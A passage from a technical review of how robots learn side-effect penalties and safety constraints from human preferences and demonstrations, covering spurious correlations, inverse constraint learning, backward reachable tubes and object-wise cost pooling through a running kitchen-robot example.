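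More comparisons helped much only in Feeding, where success rose from 6% with 780 labels to 44% with 7,140 and 60% with all 52,326. In Reacher it rose from 4% to 10%, and in Itch Scratching from 0% to 1%. All the labels came from the same 324 trajectories, so their number overstates how much the robot saw. If none of those trajectories had the spoon behind the head, more comparisons among them couldn't show that putting it there was wrong. In a simpler running task, where the true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, the learned reward roughly agreed with the true one once there were 7,140 labels.

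### What makes it worse

Tien and colleagues then removed the features that had no bearing on the true reward, which they call distractors. This drastically improved performance on Reacher, which fell almost linearly with the number of distractors left in. Removing distractors did not help on Feeding, where the problem was a relevant feature used in the wrong way. Deleting color from the kitchen robot's list of attributes would remove one shortcut, but the robot could still misuse fragility, for example by penalizing any contact with a fragile object when Ana minds only if the object falls.

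Mislabeling fewer than 3% of the pairs made the resulting policies much worse in one set of runs, where a simulated person chose according to the Bradley-Terry probabilities instead of always picking the better trajectory. The learned reward still did well on test pairs, but adding more of this data seemed to make the policies even worse. Skalse and colleagues showed that such errors can be informative, but their result assumes unlimited data, and 324 trajectories were evidently too few for it to apply.

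Missing information did even more harm. When the reward network in Feeding couldn't observe the food, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food, and success fell from 97% to 4%. A policy trained on the true reward with the same information hidden succeeded 99% of the time. The robot can apparently do the task without seeing the food if the reward is right, but learning the right reward requires observing what the person's preference depends on.

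The network also did poorly at building a complicated property out of simple ones. Scratching requires contact at a new point with limited force, and the inputs included all the necessary measurements. Removing distractors, enlarging the network and adding data all failed to produce a robot that scratched. Adding a single input indicating whether a scratch had occurred improved performance sharply. "Fragile" may well be a similarly complicated property for a robot whose inputs are pixels.

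A larger network could make the problem worse even though its learned reward looked more accurate on the training data. Tien and colleagues compared two network sizes using EPIC, a measure of the distance between two reward functions over a chosen set of states. The larger network's reward was closer to the true reward on the states in the training data (0.210 against 0.233) but further from it on the states the new policies visited (0.707 against 0.598).

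Two obvious repairs failed. The first was to penalize the policy for leaving the region that the training data covered, but the policy learned to exploit that penalty too. The second was to keep collecting labels as the policy changed. Tien and colleagues recorded ten trajectories from the latest policy, labeled them, updated the reward and the policy, and repeated this 50 times, but success remained poor. They call this test preliminary and still think that choosing better queries for labeling is promising.

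### Choosing which trajectories to rank

Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, pursued that idea for a learner that has a fixed set of recordings and can only ask a person to compare them. They built six small grid worlds with deliberate spurious correlations. In some, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples as it moves and settles when it stops. In good recordings the agent stops at the goal, so calm water predicts success, but an agent can calm the water by standing still anywhere. In another, the agent must pick up a key, and the keys are mostly yellow in training but can be any color in the test.

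IMPEC keeps an ordered list of recordings. It picks the next recording by how much its rank would reduce uncertainty about the reward network, then asks the person enough questions to place it in the list. Each position implies a comparison with every other entry, so a list of 30 recordings without ties yields 435 comparisons, most of which the person was never asked about.

With the same number of questions, IMPEC had a higher average return than ordinary preference learning in all six worlds. In the world where the agent crosses a strip of lava, the average was 17.7 with IMPEC and 8.7 with ordinary learning. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence is modest. With five runs per world, the p-value was at most 0.1 in four worlds, but 0.26 for the yellow keys, the case most like Ana's red vase. In a separate comparison with 25 runs each, 2 runs failed with IMPEC and 6 without it.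 Ordinary learning became as consistent as IMPEC once it had ten times as many labeled pairs. Both methods need some recording that breaks the correlation. If every key in the recordings is yellow, ranking the recordings can't show that color is irrelevant.

### Why penalties hide half their errors

Chen and colleagues limited recordings with low returns to a tenth of their data, to imitate settings in which failures have serious consequences. Data about side effects are also likely to contain few examples of harm, since nobody wants to break vases to provide them. The data become lopsided in another way once the robot starts to act on what it has learned.

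Suppose the robot's penalties are 9 for moving the sponge and 1 for moving the wine glass, but Ana cares only about fragility, so the right penalties are 0 for the sponge and 10 for the glass. Each step carries a penalty of 1. If the wine glass is in the way and going around it takes two extra steps, the robot moves the glass. Ana objects, possibly after it has broken, and the robot has evidence of its error. If the sponge is in the way, the robot walks up to eight extra steps to avoid moving it, and Ana has nothing to object to. The robot's records then show many trips on which the sponge stayed where it was and nobody complained. They would show the same thing if Ana did mind the sponge being moved.

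People can therefore notice that a penalty is too narrow when the robot causes harm, but a penalty that is too broad keeps the robot away from the cases that would reveal the error. When a learned reward overrates a behavior, the policy learns that behavior and people can see the result, such as an arm that spins. With a learned penalty, planning steers the robot away from things rated more harmful than they are and toward things rated less harmful than they are. The lowest-penalty route thus tends to go through things the penalty has missed. If Ana listed the robot's mistakes for a month, almost all of them would be misses, and she could not tell how many false alarms there had been.

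The same selection affects later training. In the model with two weights, Ana's objection about the wine glass would also remove the penalty on the sponge, because the only weights that fit are 0 for red and 10 for fragile. A more flexible model could instead learn "red or fragile", which fits the vase, the cup, the box and the glass. Each new harm then gives the robot more to avoid, and nothing teaches it that the sponge is safe. Over time the penalty gets broader and the robot gets slower, although nobody told it to slow down.

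How long a false alarm lasts depends partly on the format of the feedback. In the correction format, Ana has no reason to step in when the robot detours around a sponge. The repeated questioning that Tien and colleagues tried would have the same problem if the learner were fitting a penalty, since trajectories from the latest policy would never show the robot moving the sponge. The approval format is better because the robot can ask whether it would be all right to move the sponge before moving it, and Ana can answer in a few seconds.

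Some false alarms come to light without the robot asking about them. If avoiding the sponge takes ten extra steps, the robot moves it, and Ana's silence suggests that she doesn't mind. If she asks the robot to wash up with the sponge and it refuses, she'll notice. False alarms last when avoiding the penalty reduces the robot's reward by less than the penalty would, and a house can contain many of them.

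### Finding and correcting shortcuts

Most methods for correcting shortcuts come from image classification. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) compared five of them with little data and a very strong correlation, conditions not far from a household's. For four of their five datasets, they used 800 images for training and 200 for validation (choosing between versions of a model). In the symmetric versions, 98% of the images in each class followed the misleading pattern, which left only 8 training images and 2 validation images per class that broke it.

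In one dataset, a network had to judge whether a small square was dark or bright, and the brightness of the background usually predicted the answer. Before correction, the network was 97.5% accurate on the validation images but 1.8% accurate on the worst-affected group in a balanced test. It had classified every training image correctly, including the exceptions, which it had presumably memorized individually. A flexible penalty model could likewise memorize Ana's jug, learning to leave that one jug alone while still relying on "red" for everything else.

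Memorization also weakened one of the repairs. Deep Feature Reweighting retrains a network's last layer on a small set, here 32 images, in which every combination of class and misleading feature is equally common. In most cases the network already labeled all 32 correctly, so the loss was close to zero and left almost nothing to learn. For the squares, average accuracy across the groups went from 51.1% to 52.1%. Delzer and Bender had drawn the 32 images from the training data to keep the comparison fair, and they expect fresh images would have worked better.

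The most consistent method was Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation, which had the highest average group accuracy in six of nine cases and reached 94.5% for the squares. It alters an image just enough to change the network's answer and shows the result to a teacher. If the teacher says that the correct answer hasn't changed, the method adds the altered image to the training data with its original label. For the kitchen robot, this could mean turning the vase in the picture from red to clear until the predicted penalty disappears, then asking Ana whether she would still mind. If she would, the altered picture can take the place of the jug in the training data. The method didn't help on one version of a set of tissue images, where average group accuracy stayed the same and accuracy for the worst group fell from 42% to 36%.

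The counterfactual method also had an advantage, because its teacher in these experiments was a second network trained on balanced data. The other four methods needed labels showing which images contained the misleading feature, and somebody has to know what that feature is before they can label it. The automatic labeling tool that Delzer and Bender tried worked well only when the feature was as simple as background brightness. It produced no usable labels when hair color was confounded with gender. Choosing the best version of a corrected model was also unreliable with only two validation images in each of the rare groups. In Ana's case the correlation is perfect, so those groups are empty, and Delzer and Bender note that only the counterfactual method can work then.

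Two other studies from 2026 deal with learned rewards directly. One, *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, considers reward models for language models, which can come to favor long answers or a certain style. It splits what the model extracts from an answer into causal factors and factors that should not affect the reward, then filters out the second group. The goal is a reward that stays the same when only the length or style changes. For the kitchen robot, it would be hard to tell which factor is causal, because Ana's answers support color and fragility equally.

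Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, get the missing information from the person. In their example, someone always prefers that a robot pick up a large red box over a small blue one, and says the reason is size. A language model turns the reason into a direction in the space the reward network uses to represent trajectories, and training pushes the network to account for the preference by differences along that direction. They tested this in simulation by swapping the colors after training. They report up to 1.5 times the reward accuracy of their baselines under this kind of shift, and up to twice the policy performance on new tasks.

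These results apply only partly to side-effect penalties. A model that labels actions as harmless, mild or severe is a classifier, so it can memorize exceptions and pick up easy features as Delzer and Bender describe. But they measured accuracy on fixed sets of images, and some of Tien and colleagues' rewards were more than 99% accurate on test pairs yet failed when a policy was optimized against them. A corrected penalty would have to hold up under the same kind of optimization. The methods that worked best also relied on information beyond the original judgments, from either a teacher who could label altered cases or a person who could state a reason.

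## What constraints inferred from safe demonstrations capture

When Ana disapproves of moving the vase, the robot has direct evidence that she objects to something. Recordings of careful people at work contain no such evidence, because nothing goes wrong in them. Inverse constraint learning tries to infer what the person was avoiding from these safe recordings and, usually, a known task reward. If another behavior would have earned more reward than what the person did, the learner infers that it was forbidden.

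Suppose Ana takes a plate from the left shelf. She could get it in four movements by pushing the vase aside, but she reaches around the vase in six. If every movement carries a penalty of 1, a robot watching her can infer that avoiding something about the quicker way was worth at least two extra movements to her. She also leaves the wine glass alone, but it wasn't in her way, so the robot learns nothing from that. The vase is fragile, red, hers and on the left shelf, so the robot can't tell which of these made her reach around it.

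In this work, a constraint is a cost function and a limit on the total cost. If the limit is zero, the agent may never do anything that has a cost. A penalty function with a large enough weight has nearly the same effect.

### A game between a policy and a constraint

Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, treat the problem as a game between two players. The policy player looks for the most rewarding policy that is at least as safe as the expert's. The constraint player looks for the constraint that makes the learner's behavior look worst compared with the expert's. If J(π, f) is the expected total of f when an agent follows policy π, the game is

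max over c and λ ≥ 0, min over π, of J(π_E, r − λc) − J(π, r − λc)

where π_E is the expert's policy, r the task reward, c the constraint's cost function and λ its weight. The expression r − λc has the same form as a task reward minus a weighted penalty.

In the kitchen, the policy player might start by pushing the vase aside to get the plate. Ana never did that, so the constraint player puts a cost on it. The policy player then tries the next most rewarding way, perhaps pushing the cup aside, and the constraint player puts a cost on that too. In every round, the constraint player considers all the policies tried so far.

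Kim and colleagues prove that at least one constraint found during the game leads to a policy that earns at least as much reward as the expert and violates the true constraint by at most a small extra amount. This amount shrinks as the number of rounds grows. The expert doesn't have to be optimal. But the guarantee is about behavior on the demonstrated task, and the learned constraint can still be wrong. If two constraints differ only in states the expert never visits, the demonstrations don't provide evidence for one over the other.

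The game also requires the learner to try out policies, some of which may cause harm. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, avoid this by fitting a model of the dynamics to the safe demonstrations. They use the model to generate slightly more rewarding variations on each demonstration, and train the constraint to forbid them. They also use the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions, which describe an optimum under constraints. Under these conditions, if a small change would have raised the reward, some constraint must have kept the expert from making it. The learner can therefore infer much more from Ana's reach around the vase than from the straight movement before it, which reveals very little. In simulated control tasks, this method recovered constraints better than earlier methods that learn from fixed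 recordings, even though those also had recordings of possibly unsafe behavior. The method assumes that the expert is close to optimal, so if Ana reached around the vase out of habit, the learner would still treat pushing it as forbidden.

### Why several tasks narrow the answer

With only one task, the constraint player can do well by forbidding too much. Learners of this kind usually add some randomness to their policies, so they visit every state they can reach. The constraint player can then penalize every state the expert didn't visit without penalizing the expert. After watching Ana fetch one plate, the robot might avoid the sponge, the window and the far half of the kitchen.

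Kim and colleagues address this by using demonstrations of several tasks that have different rewards but share one constraint. If Ana also washes up with the red sponge, a constraint against moving the sponge penalizes her own behavior, so the constraint player has to drop it. The player also has to drop the rule "red", because the sponge is red, but can keep "red and fragile". Each further task can remove more false alarms. A task in which Ana again goes out of her way can also reveal something new that she avoids.

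Assuming a shared constraint works well for Kim and colleagues' example of a kitchen robot, which shouldn't break a plate whatever its task. It works less well for side effects in general. Moving the vase can be a side effect of fetching a plate but a necessary part of changing the flowers' water. If Ana demonstrates both tasks, a learner that assumes one constraint for all tasks will infer that she doesn't mind anyone moving the vase.

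Determining the constraint exactly takes a great many tasks. Kim and colleagues' condition requires as many distinct expert policies as there are pairs of a state and an action, which would be 500 for a robot with 100 positions and 5 actions. Every policy must be optimal for its task, the constraint must cost each of them some reward, and none may be a mixture of the others. They consider this too strong a goal and prove a weaker result for tasks drawn at random from a fixed distribution. The number of tasks needed is then of the order of

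log(|F| / δ) · (2T)² / ε²

where |F| is the number of candidate constraints, T the length of a task, ε the tolerated error and δ the probability that the guarantee fails. Because of the logarithm, going from the 15 "and" rules to all 65,536 yes/no rules raises this number only about two and a half times when δ is 5%. But the result promises good behavior only on average over tasks from the same distribution. If wine glasses are rarely in the way during those tasks, a constraint can meet the guarantee and still be wrong about wine glasses.

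Kim and colleagues tested the method on a simulated four-legged robot called Ant. In the single-task experiments, the robot had to stay below a speed limit or on one side of a line. They recovered both constraints, but they had restricted the candidates to linear functions of the relevant feature (speed or position), so the method didn't have to identify that feature. The multi-task experiment used a maze whose walls the robot could pass through, though doing so incurred a penalty. A network trained on one task learned spurious walls that would have blocked more than half of the ten tasks. Training ten networks separately and averaging their outputs or taking the maximum didn't work either. A single network trained on all ten tasks approximately recovered the real walls.

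A learner can also choose which tasks it sees demonstrated. The algorithm in *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) picks start and goal states so that the resulting demonstrations reduce its uncertainty about the constraint. In Ana's case, the robot could ask her to fetch something from behind the wine glass.

### Failure and inevitable failure

*Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) shows that what a robot learns from demonstrations depends on the expert's physical abilities. This holds even if the expert never makes a mistake and demonstrates every task the robot could need.

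They distinguish two sets of states. The failure set, F, contains the states in which the failure has already happened, such as a wine glass lying in pieces. The backward reachable tube of F contains the states from which failure can no longer be avoided:

BRT(F) = all states from which, whatever the agent does, some disturbance can lead into F

A disturbance is an outside influence such as wind or friction. The tube always includes the failure set. A glass that has just slid off the table is still whole, but it is also in the tube if nobody can catch it in time.

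The failure set is the same for every robot, but the tube depends on how each one moves. Suppose a robot is rolling straight toward a vase and can only brake. At speed v and braking rate a, it needs v² / 2a to stop. From 1 m/s, a sluggish robot that brakes at 1 m/s² needs 50 cm, while an agile robot that brakes at 5 m/s² needs 10 cm. If they are moving at that speed 30 cm from the vase, the sluggish robot is certain to hit it, but the agile one can still stop in time.

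Qadri and colleagues' lemma states that an expert who avoids the failure set behaves exactly like one who avoids the tube. The proof has two steps:

1. An agent that enters the tube can't be sure of staying out of the failure set. A policy that always stays out of the failure set, even under the worst disturbances, therefore never enters the tube.
2. The failure set is part of the tube, so a policy that never enters the tube never enters the failure set.

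Both requirements allow the same policies, so the most rewarding policy is the same under either. Safe demonstrations can't show which requirement the expert had in mind.

A further theorem shows that an ideal learner ends up with the tube. The learner first finds a policy without any constraint, with enough randomness to reach every state. It then trains a classifier to tell that policy's states from the expert's. The best possible classifier gives state s the score

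c(s) = log( ρ_L(s) / ρ_E(s) )

where ρ_L and ρ_E are how often the learner and the expert visit the state. If the learner spends 2% of its time in a state and the expert 1%, the score is log 2, or about 0.7. If the expert never visits the state, the score is infinite and the state counts as forbidden. The theorem assumes that the expert visits every state outside the tube at least occasionally, so the forbidden states are exactly those in the tube. In practice, demonstrations of many tasks have to provide this coverage, and any safe state they miss becomes forbidden as well.

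*Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (Yang and Sibai, 2025) points out a related source of excess caution. Its learner compares the expert with a reference controller that pursues the task without regard to safety. If the expert departs from the reference controller's behavior for a reason other than safety, the learner may forbid the states the expert skipped. For example, if Ana always walks to the table past the window because she likes the view, the robot may learn to avoid the direct route.

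### The agile car and the sluggish car

Qadri and colleagues tested the theory on a simulated car that had to drive around a circular obstacle of radius 1. An agile version could adjust its forward speed and its turning rate by up to 1.5 in either direction, and a sluggish version by up to 0.7. Both moved forward at 0.6 by default, and disturbances could push them at up to 0.6 along each axis. When facing the obstacle, the agile version can therefore back away at 0.9, but the sluggish version at only 0.1, so a disturbance can push the sluggish version into the obstacle.

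For each car, Qadri and colleagues collected about 200 demonstrations, with different starts and goals, from expert policies trained with full knowledge of the obstacle. They ran Kim and colleagues' multi-task method on the demonstrations and computed the true tubes separately with a numerical solver. The sluggish car had the larger tube, and each learned constraint roughly matched the tube of the car it came from. Qadri and colleagues attribute the differences to the demonstrations' limited coverage. The agile car's tube was nearly the same as the obstacle, which they think is why earlier work, mostly on agile systems, gave the impression that these methods recover the failure set itself.

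Qadri and colleagues show mathematically, but do not test experimentally, that using one car's constraint for the other can cause problems. If the agile car uses the sluggish car's constraint, it has to avoid states from which it could easily recover. In the braking example, a robot that uses the sluggish robot's constraint has to be below 0.77 m/s when it is 30 cm from the vase, even if it is agile enough to stop from 1.73 m/s. It would look unnecessarily slow around vases, though nobody had objected to its speed.

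Transferring a constraint from an agile car to a sluggish one is safer. If the agile car can always avoid the obstacle, its constraint is the failure set itself, and by the lemma a sluggish car that avoids the failure set also stays out of its own tube. The sluggish car must plan ahead with a good model of its own movement, because if it checked only the immediate effect of its next action, it would start braking too late. A constraint from a moderately agile car can make a sluggish one overcautious, because the sluggish car must avoid every state from which it would drift into the other car's tube.

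Skalse and colleagues found a similar problem for rewards in their result about hard floors and carpets. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, find that even when the constraints are known, a reward learned without restrictions on its form doesn't carry over to slightly different dynamics and arbitrary new constraints. People's demonstrations can also reflect the limits of their equipment. *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human* (2025) describes experts whose control interface makes them move slowly and in separate segments, and notes that standard methods infer rewards with the same limits built in.

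Learning the tube is useful if the robot stays the same. Qadri and colleagues compare the tube to a value function, which gives the total future reward to expect from each state. Both are harder to reuse on another system but make planning easier. Yang and Sibai take advantage of this by using a learned constraint to train a safety filter, which changes a controller's action only when the action would lead somewhere unsafe. In four simulated systems, the filter performed about as well as one trained with the true safety labels.

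To recover the failure set, Qadri and colleagues suggest collecting demonstrations under several different dynamics, learning a constraint from each, and keeping only the states that all the constraints forbid. The maximum that failed in Kim and colleagues' maze instead forbids every state that any one constraint forbids. For the two braking robots, the intersection is the agile robot's tube, because that tube lies entirely inside the sluggish robot's. Combining constraints therefore helps only if the robots are agile in different ways, for example if one brakes well and another steers well. The intersection also leaves out any harmful state that even one constraint misses.

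Qadri and colleagues leave this idea to future work. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) has a similar result for rewards. It gives conditions under which observing experts in at least two sufficiently different environments determines the reward up to an added constant. Qadri and colleagues also suggest learning the constraint from features that don't depend on the dynamics. For example, a constraint on whether the vase is broken would apply to any robot, however it brakes, unlike a constraint on speed and distance.

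### Constraints moved to new conditions

Several groups have tested whether a learned constraint still works when conditions change. In an early example, *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2021) moved a constraint from one simulated robot to others. *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition* (Jang, Song and Park, 2023) separated the constraint from the task and tested it with objects of new shapes. *ILCL* (Cho, Jang and Park, 2025) learned constraints on the order of events, written as logical formulas.

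| Study | Example of a constraint | Changed in the test | Kept the same | New type of object? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anwar and colleagues | Stay out of the region where x is below −3 | The robot's body and, for one robot, its task | The forbidden region | No objects involved |
| Jang and colleagues | Don't tilt the carried object more than 15° | The object's shape, and the start and goal | The limit, and a direct reading of the tilt | New shapes, but tilting was wrong for all of them |
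| Cho and colleagues | Always avoid red regions, and avoid blue ones until reaching green | The number, size and position of the regions | The three colors and what they meant | No |

Anwar and colleagues learned a constraint from a robot called Ant, then applied it to an Ant with two disabled legs and to a simple robot called Point. Most of Ant's measurements describe its own body and have no counterpart in Point, so for Point they retrained the constraint using only the x and y coordinates. This required knowing that position was what mattered. They also compared their method with one based on imitation learning, which did just as well on the original robot. On the new robots, the imitation-based method never violated the constraint, but it earned less reward than a robot that ignored the constraint altogether. It was far too restrictive, which a count of violations alone would not have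 shown.

Jang and colleagues address a different shortcut, in which the learned constraint includes parts of the task. If every demonstration ends at the same table, being far from that table may look forbidden. They write the total reward as

r = r_task + r_constraint

and estimate the total from the demonstrations. The task part may use only a few features chosen by hand, such as the positions of the tray and the goal. Within that limit, they choose the task part that accounts for as much of the expert's behavior as possible and treat the rest as the constraint. For a new task, they replace the task part and keep the constraint. The designers therefore don't need to know the task reward in advance, only the features it can depend on.

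In the tray-carrying experiment, the learner saw 32 demonstrations with a bar-shaped object. The test covered 6,000 simulated cases with the bar and two new shapes. Jang and colleagues report that the learner achieved success rates of up to 89.1% and, with the new shapes, outperformed the next best method by up to 72%. In a separate experiment, a real robot arm that had learned with a bar also carried a T-shaped object without tilting it far.

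These are new objects, but the robot didn't have to work out whether the constraint applied to them. Its inputs included the object's tilt, and every object had to stay upright. The test had no object that could safely be tipped over, such as a sponge, so it couldn't show whether the robot would apply the constraint where it wasn't needed. The method also wouldn't settle Ana's case, because fetching a plate explains neither "red" nor "fragile" and both would remain in the constraint part.

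Cho and colleagues express constraints as formulas that combine simple thresholds with words such as "always", "eventually" and "until", so a constraint can depend on what happened earlier. A genetic algorithm searches for formulas by repeatedly recombining and altering candidates. It favors short formulas that rule out many of the learner's earlier attempts, and gives a score of zero to any formula that an expert demonstration violates. The method alternates between this search and training a policy that obeys the best formula so far, as in Kim and colleagues' game.

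In the example from the table, the true rule was to stay more than 0.2 from red regions at all times and more than 0.25 from blue ones until within 0.08 of a green one. From 20 demonstrations, the method found nearly the same rule, with thresholds of 0.205, 0.267 and 0.081. Other tests changed the shape of the surface a roller had to wipe, or the angle of the hole a gripper had to put a peg in. The holes tilted by at most 10° in training and by 45° or 90° in testing. In the new settings, the earlier methods, including those of Kim and colleagues and Jang and colleagues, violated the true constraint in more than 85.9% of runs, except for one method that often got stuck at the start. Most of those methods evaluate each moment separately, so they can't represent a rule that changes once the agent reaches green.

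Cho and colleagues' method had the fewest violations throughout, but still violated the true constraint in 63.3% of runs on the peg task. This was partly because the policy sometimes violated the learned formula to gain reward, and a single step in violation was enough for a run to count. To evaluate the formulas separately from the policy, they took one example formula for each task and looked only at runs that satisfied it. On average, 7.8% of those runs violated the true constraint.

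The formulas carried over to new layouts because one of the inputs was the distance to the nearest red region, wherever it was. Cho and colleagues supplied every method with the features that the true constraint depended on. The learner had to find the thresholds and the order of events, but its inputs already divided the world into red, green and blue regions. A dangerous yellow region would have had no corresponding input, so no formula could have included it.

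## Cost functions that score each object separately

Many learned penalties take in the whole scene as one long list of numbers, with a fixed slot for each object. They have no input like Cho and colleagues' distance to the nearest red region, and what they learn about one slot doesn't apply to the others.

Suppose the kitchen robot's list has three slots with four yes/no attributes each, which makes 12 numbers. The vase is in slot 1, the cup in slot 2 and the box in slot 3. To predict the penalty for moving an object, the robot fills in that object's attributes, sets the other slots to 0 and computes a weighted sum. Ana's answers about the vase and the cup change the weights for slots 1 and 2. The weights for slot 3 stay at 0, because the box has none of the attributes. If the wine glass later takes the box's slot, the robot predicts no penalty for moving it, even if it has learned from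 slots 1 and 2 that fragility matters. The vase would also lose its penalty if it moved to slot 3, and a fourth object would have no slot. Even without slots, a network that takes in a whole image can tie its answer to one part of the picture, as Geirhos and colleagues' network did with the stars and moons.

The alternative is to describe each object by its own short list xᵢ, apply the same scoring function g to every object, and then combine the scores:

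C(x₁, …, xₙ) = ρ( pool( g(x₁), …, g(xₙ) ) )

"Pool" is an operation such as a sum or a maximum, and ρ is an optional last step such as rescaling. A sum or a maximum is the same in any order, so the cost can't depend on where an object is in the list. Both operations work for any number of scores, so a new object needs no new weights. Every answer Ana gives trains the same g. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) uses a cost of this form for a robot arm.

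Suppose the robot carries three objects on a tray, described by 12 yes/no numbers, four for each object. There are 2^12 = 4,096 possible trays, and so 2^4,096 possible rules for which trays deserve a penalty. If a tray deserves a penalty whenever at least one object on it does, the robot has to decide only about the 16 kinds of object, which leaves 65,536 rules. These are the same 65,536 rules as before, and Ana's three answers still leave 16,384 of them. Sharing g stops the robot from learning to penalize whatever is in slot 1, but it could still learn to penalize red objects.

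The robot has to score each object before it combines the scores. If it pooled the attributes first, recording only that the tray held something red and something fragile, it would describe a red sponge beside a clear wine glass the same way as a red wine glass beside a clear sponge.

### Type labels and whitelisting

An object's description often includes its type as a one-hot code, a list with a 1 for the object's own type and a 0 for every other known type. Ngui and colleagues use types such as laptop, cup and vase alongside yes/no attributes such as open, fragile and hot. The type label reintroduces the object's identity, because g can learn a separate penalty for each type. A penalty on vases and cups fits Ana's answers as well as a penalty on fragile objects does. If every object in the house had its own type, the label would identify each object just as a slot number does.

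Suppose the description contains only the object's type and whether it is fragile, and the predicted penalty is a weighted sum of these features. Gradient descent from zero finds the weights with the smallest sum of squares that fit the training penalties. For the vase and the cup, these are 6.7 for "fragile" and 3.3 for each of the two types. The robot has never seen a wine glass, so the weight for that type is still 0 and the predicted penalty is 6.7 instead of 10. If the robot has seen k fragile types with a penalty of 10 each, the weight on fragility is 10k / (k + 1). This is 5 for one type and 9 for nine types, and seeing more vases alone wouldn't raise it.

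*Worrying about the Vase* (TurnTrout, 2018) proposed whitelisting, an early object-based penalty that relied only on object types. The agent learns from examples which changes are acceptable and is penalized for all others. For every object, it keeps a probability for each class the object might belong to. If an action shifts probability from one class to another and that change is not on the whitelist, the penalty is proportional to the amount shifted. When a vase breaks and 0.9 of the probability moves from "vase" to "shards", the penalty is 0.9 times some weight. In 100 randomly generated grid worlds, an ordinary learning agent broke over 80 vases, while the whitelisting agent broke none at reasonable levels of simulated sensor noise.

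Whitelisting penalizes any change that nobody has shown the agent, so gaps in the training data lead to false alarms instead of misses like those of the robot in Ana's kitchen. But it only penalizes changes of class. Ana's steel pan is still a pan after the robot moves it, so the robot gets no penalty even though she objects to anyone moving it. In TurnTrout's example, passing a powerful magnet over a hard drive destroys the data but leaves a hard drive. A variant replaces the classes with points in a learned space and measures how far a change is from the nearest permitted one, but TurnTrout doubted that even this would capture the damage to the data. The method also assumes that the agent keeps dividing the world into the same objects. An agent that came to regard a tiled floor as many separate tiles might no longer count removing them as a side effect.

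### How to combine the scores

The choice of pooling decides what happens when a scene contains many objects. A sum adds the scores and a maximum keeps only the highest. A soft maximum is a smooth compromise:

S = τ · ln( exp(g₁/τ) + … + exp(gₙ/τ) )

S approaches the maximum as the temperature τ approaches 0. Ngui and colleagues use τ = 0.5. The table shows the pooled score at that temperature for a g that gives each vase 10 and each harmless object 0.1 rather than 0, because learned scores are rarely exact.

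| Objects affected | Sum | Maximum | Soft maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 harmless objects | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.65 |
| 12 harmless objects | 1.2 | 0.1 | 1.34 |
| 100 harmless objects | 10 | 0.1 | 2.40 |
| 1 vase and 11 harmless objects | 11.1 | 10 | 10.00 |
| 2 vases | 20 | 10 | 10.35 |
| 100 vases | 1,000 | 10 | 12.30 |

Summing the scores lets small errors add up until a hundred harmless objects count as much as a vase. Taking the maximum makes breaking a hundred vases no worse than breaking one, a fault that some of the designed penalties share. The soft maximum has a little of both problems. If n objects all have the score g, the formula reduces to g + τ ln n. With τ = 0.5, going from 3 to 12 equally harmless objects raises the pooled score by 0.5 × ln 4 = 0.69.

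If the robot incurs this cost at every step, ten steps through the fuller room cost 6.9 more than ten steps through the emptier one, and the robot may take a shorter but more harmful route to get out sooner. The rise nearly disappears when the room also contains something much more harmful. Next to a vase with a score of 10, the 11 harmless objects add less than a millionth. Ngui and colleagues also pass the pooled score through a function that keeps it positive and rescale it to between 0 and 1, so the rise in their final cost would differ.

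A lower temperature reduces this rise. At 0.1, going from 3 to 12 objects adds only 0.14. Subtracting τ ln n cancels the rise exactly, but then harmless objects lower the penalty for harmful ones. At a temperature of 0.5, a vase among 99 objects with much lower scores would count as 7.7 instead of 10.

A plain maximum avoids these problems, but it can make learning harder. Suppose Ana objects when the robot carries off a tray with a vase and a sponge, and doesn't say which of them she minds. With a maximum, training changes only the higher score, so if the sponge's score starts slightly higher, the whole correction goes to the sponge. With a sum, both scores change equally. A soft maximum divides the correction in proportion to exp(gᵢ/τ), so objects with equal scores get equal shares. At a temperature τ of 0.5, an object whose score is higher by 1 gets about seven times the share of the other.

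The best recent comparison of pooling methods tests a policy rather than a penalty. In *Object Count Generalization Is an Interface Problem*, Mattes, Abdeldayem and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to arrange a few cubes and tested it with up to 30. A network scores every other cube relative to the one the robot is moving, and the robot pools these scores by taking the minimum. They argue that the closest obstacle is the most likely to cause a collision, and that a neighbor 5 cm away gives the same score among three objects as among thirty. They then retrained the system with a mean in place of the minimum, and with a weighted mean whose weights a second network learns.

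| Task | Cubes in training | Minimum | Mean | Learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking, average success beyond training counts | 1–7 | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| Stacking, success with 30 cubes | 1–7 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Pyramid, average success beyond training counts | 1–6 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| Pyramid, success with 30 cubes | 1–6 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.43 |

The minimum was best for stacking and the learned weights were best for the pyramid, so Mattes and colleagues don't recommend one method for every task. All three versions accept any number of cubes, but that doesn't guarantee good behavior with many cubes, and success fell in every case as the number grew. Some of the drop has little to do with pooling, because a robot in a crowded scene knocks over more of what it has already built.

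### Relative and absolute positions

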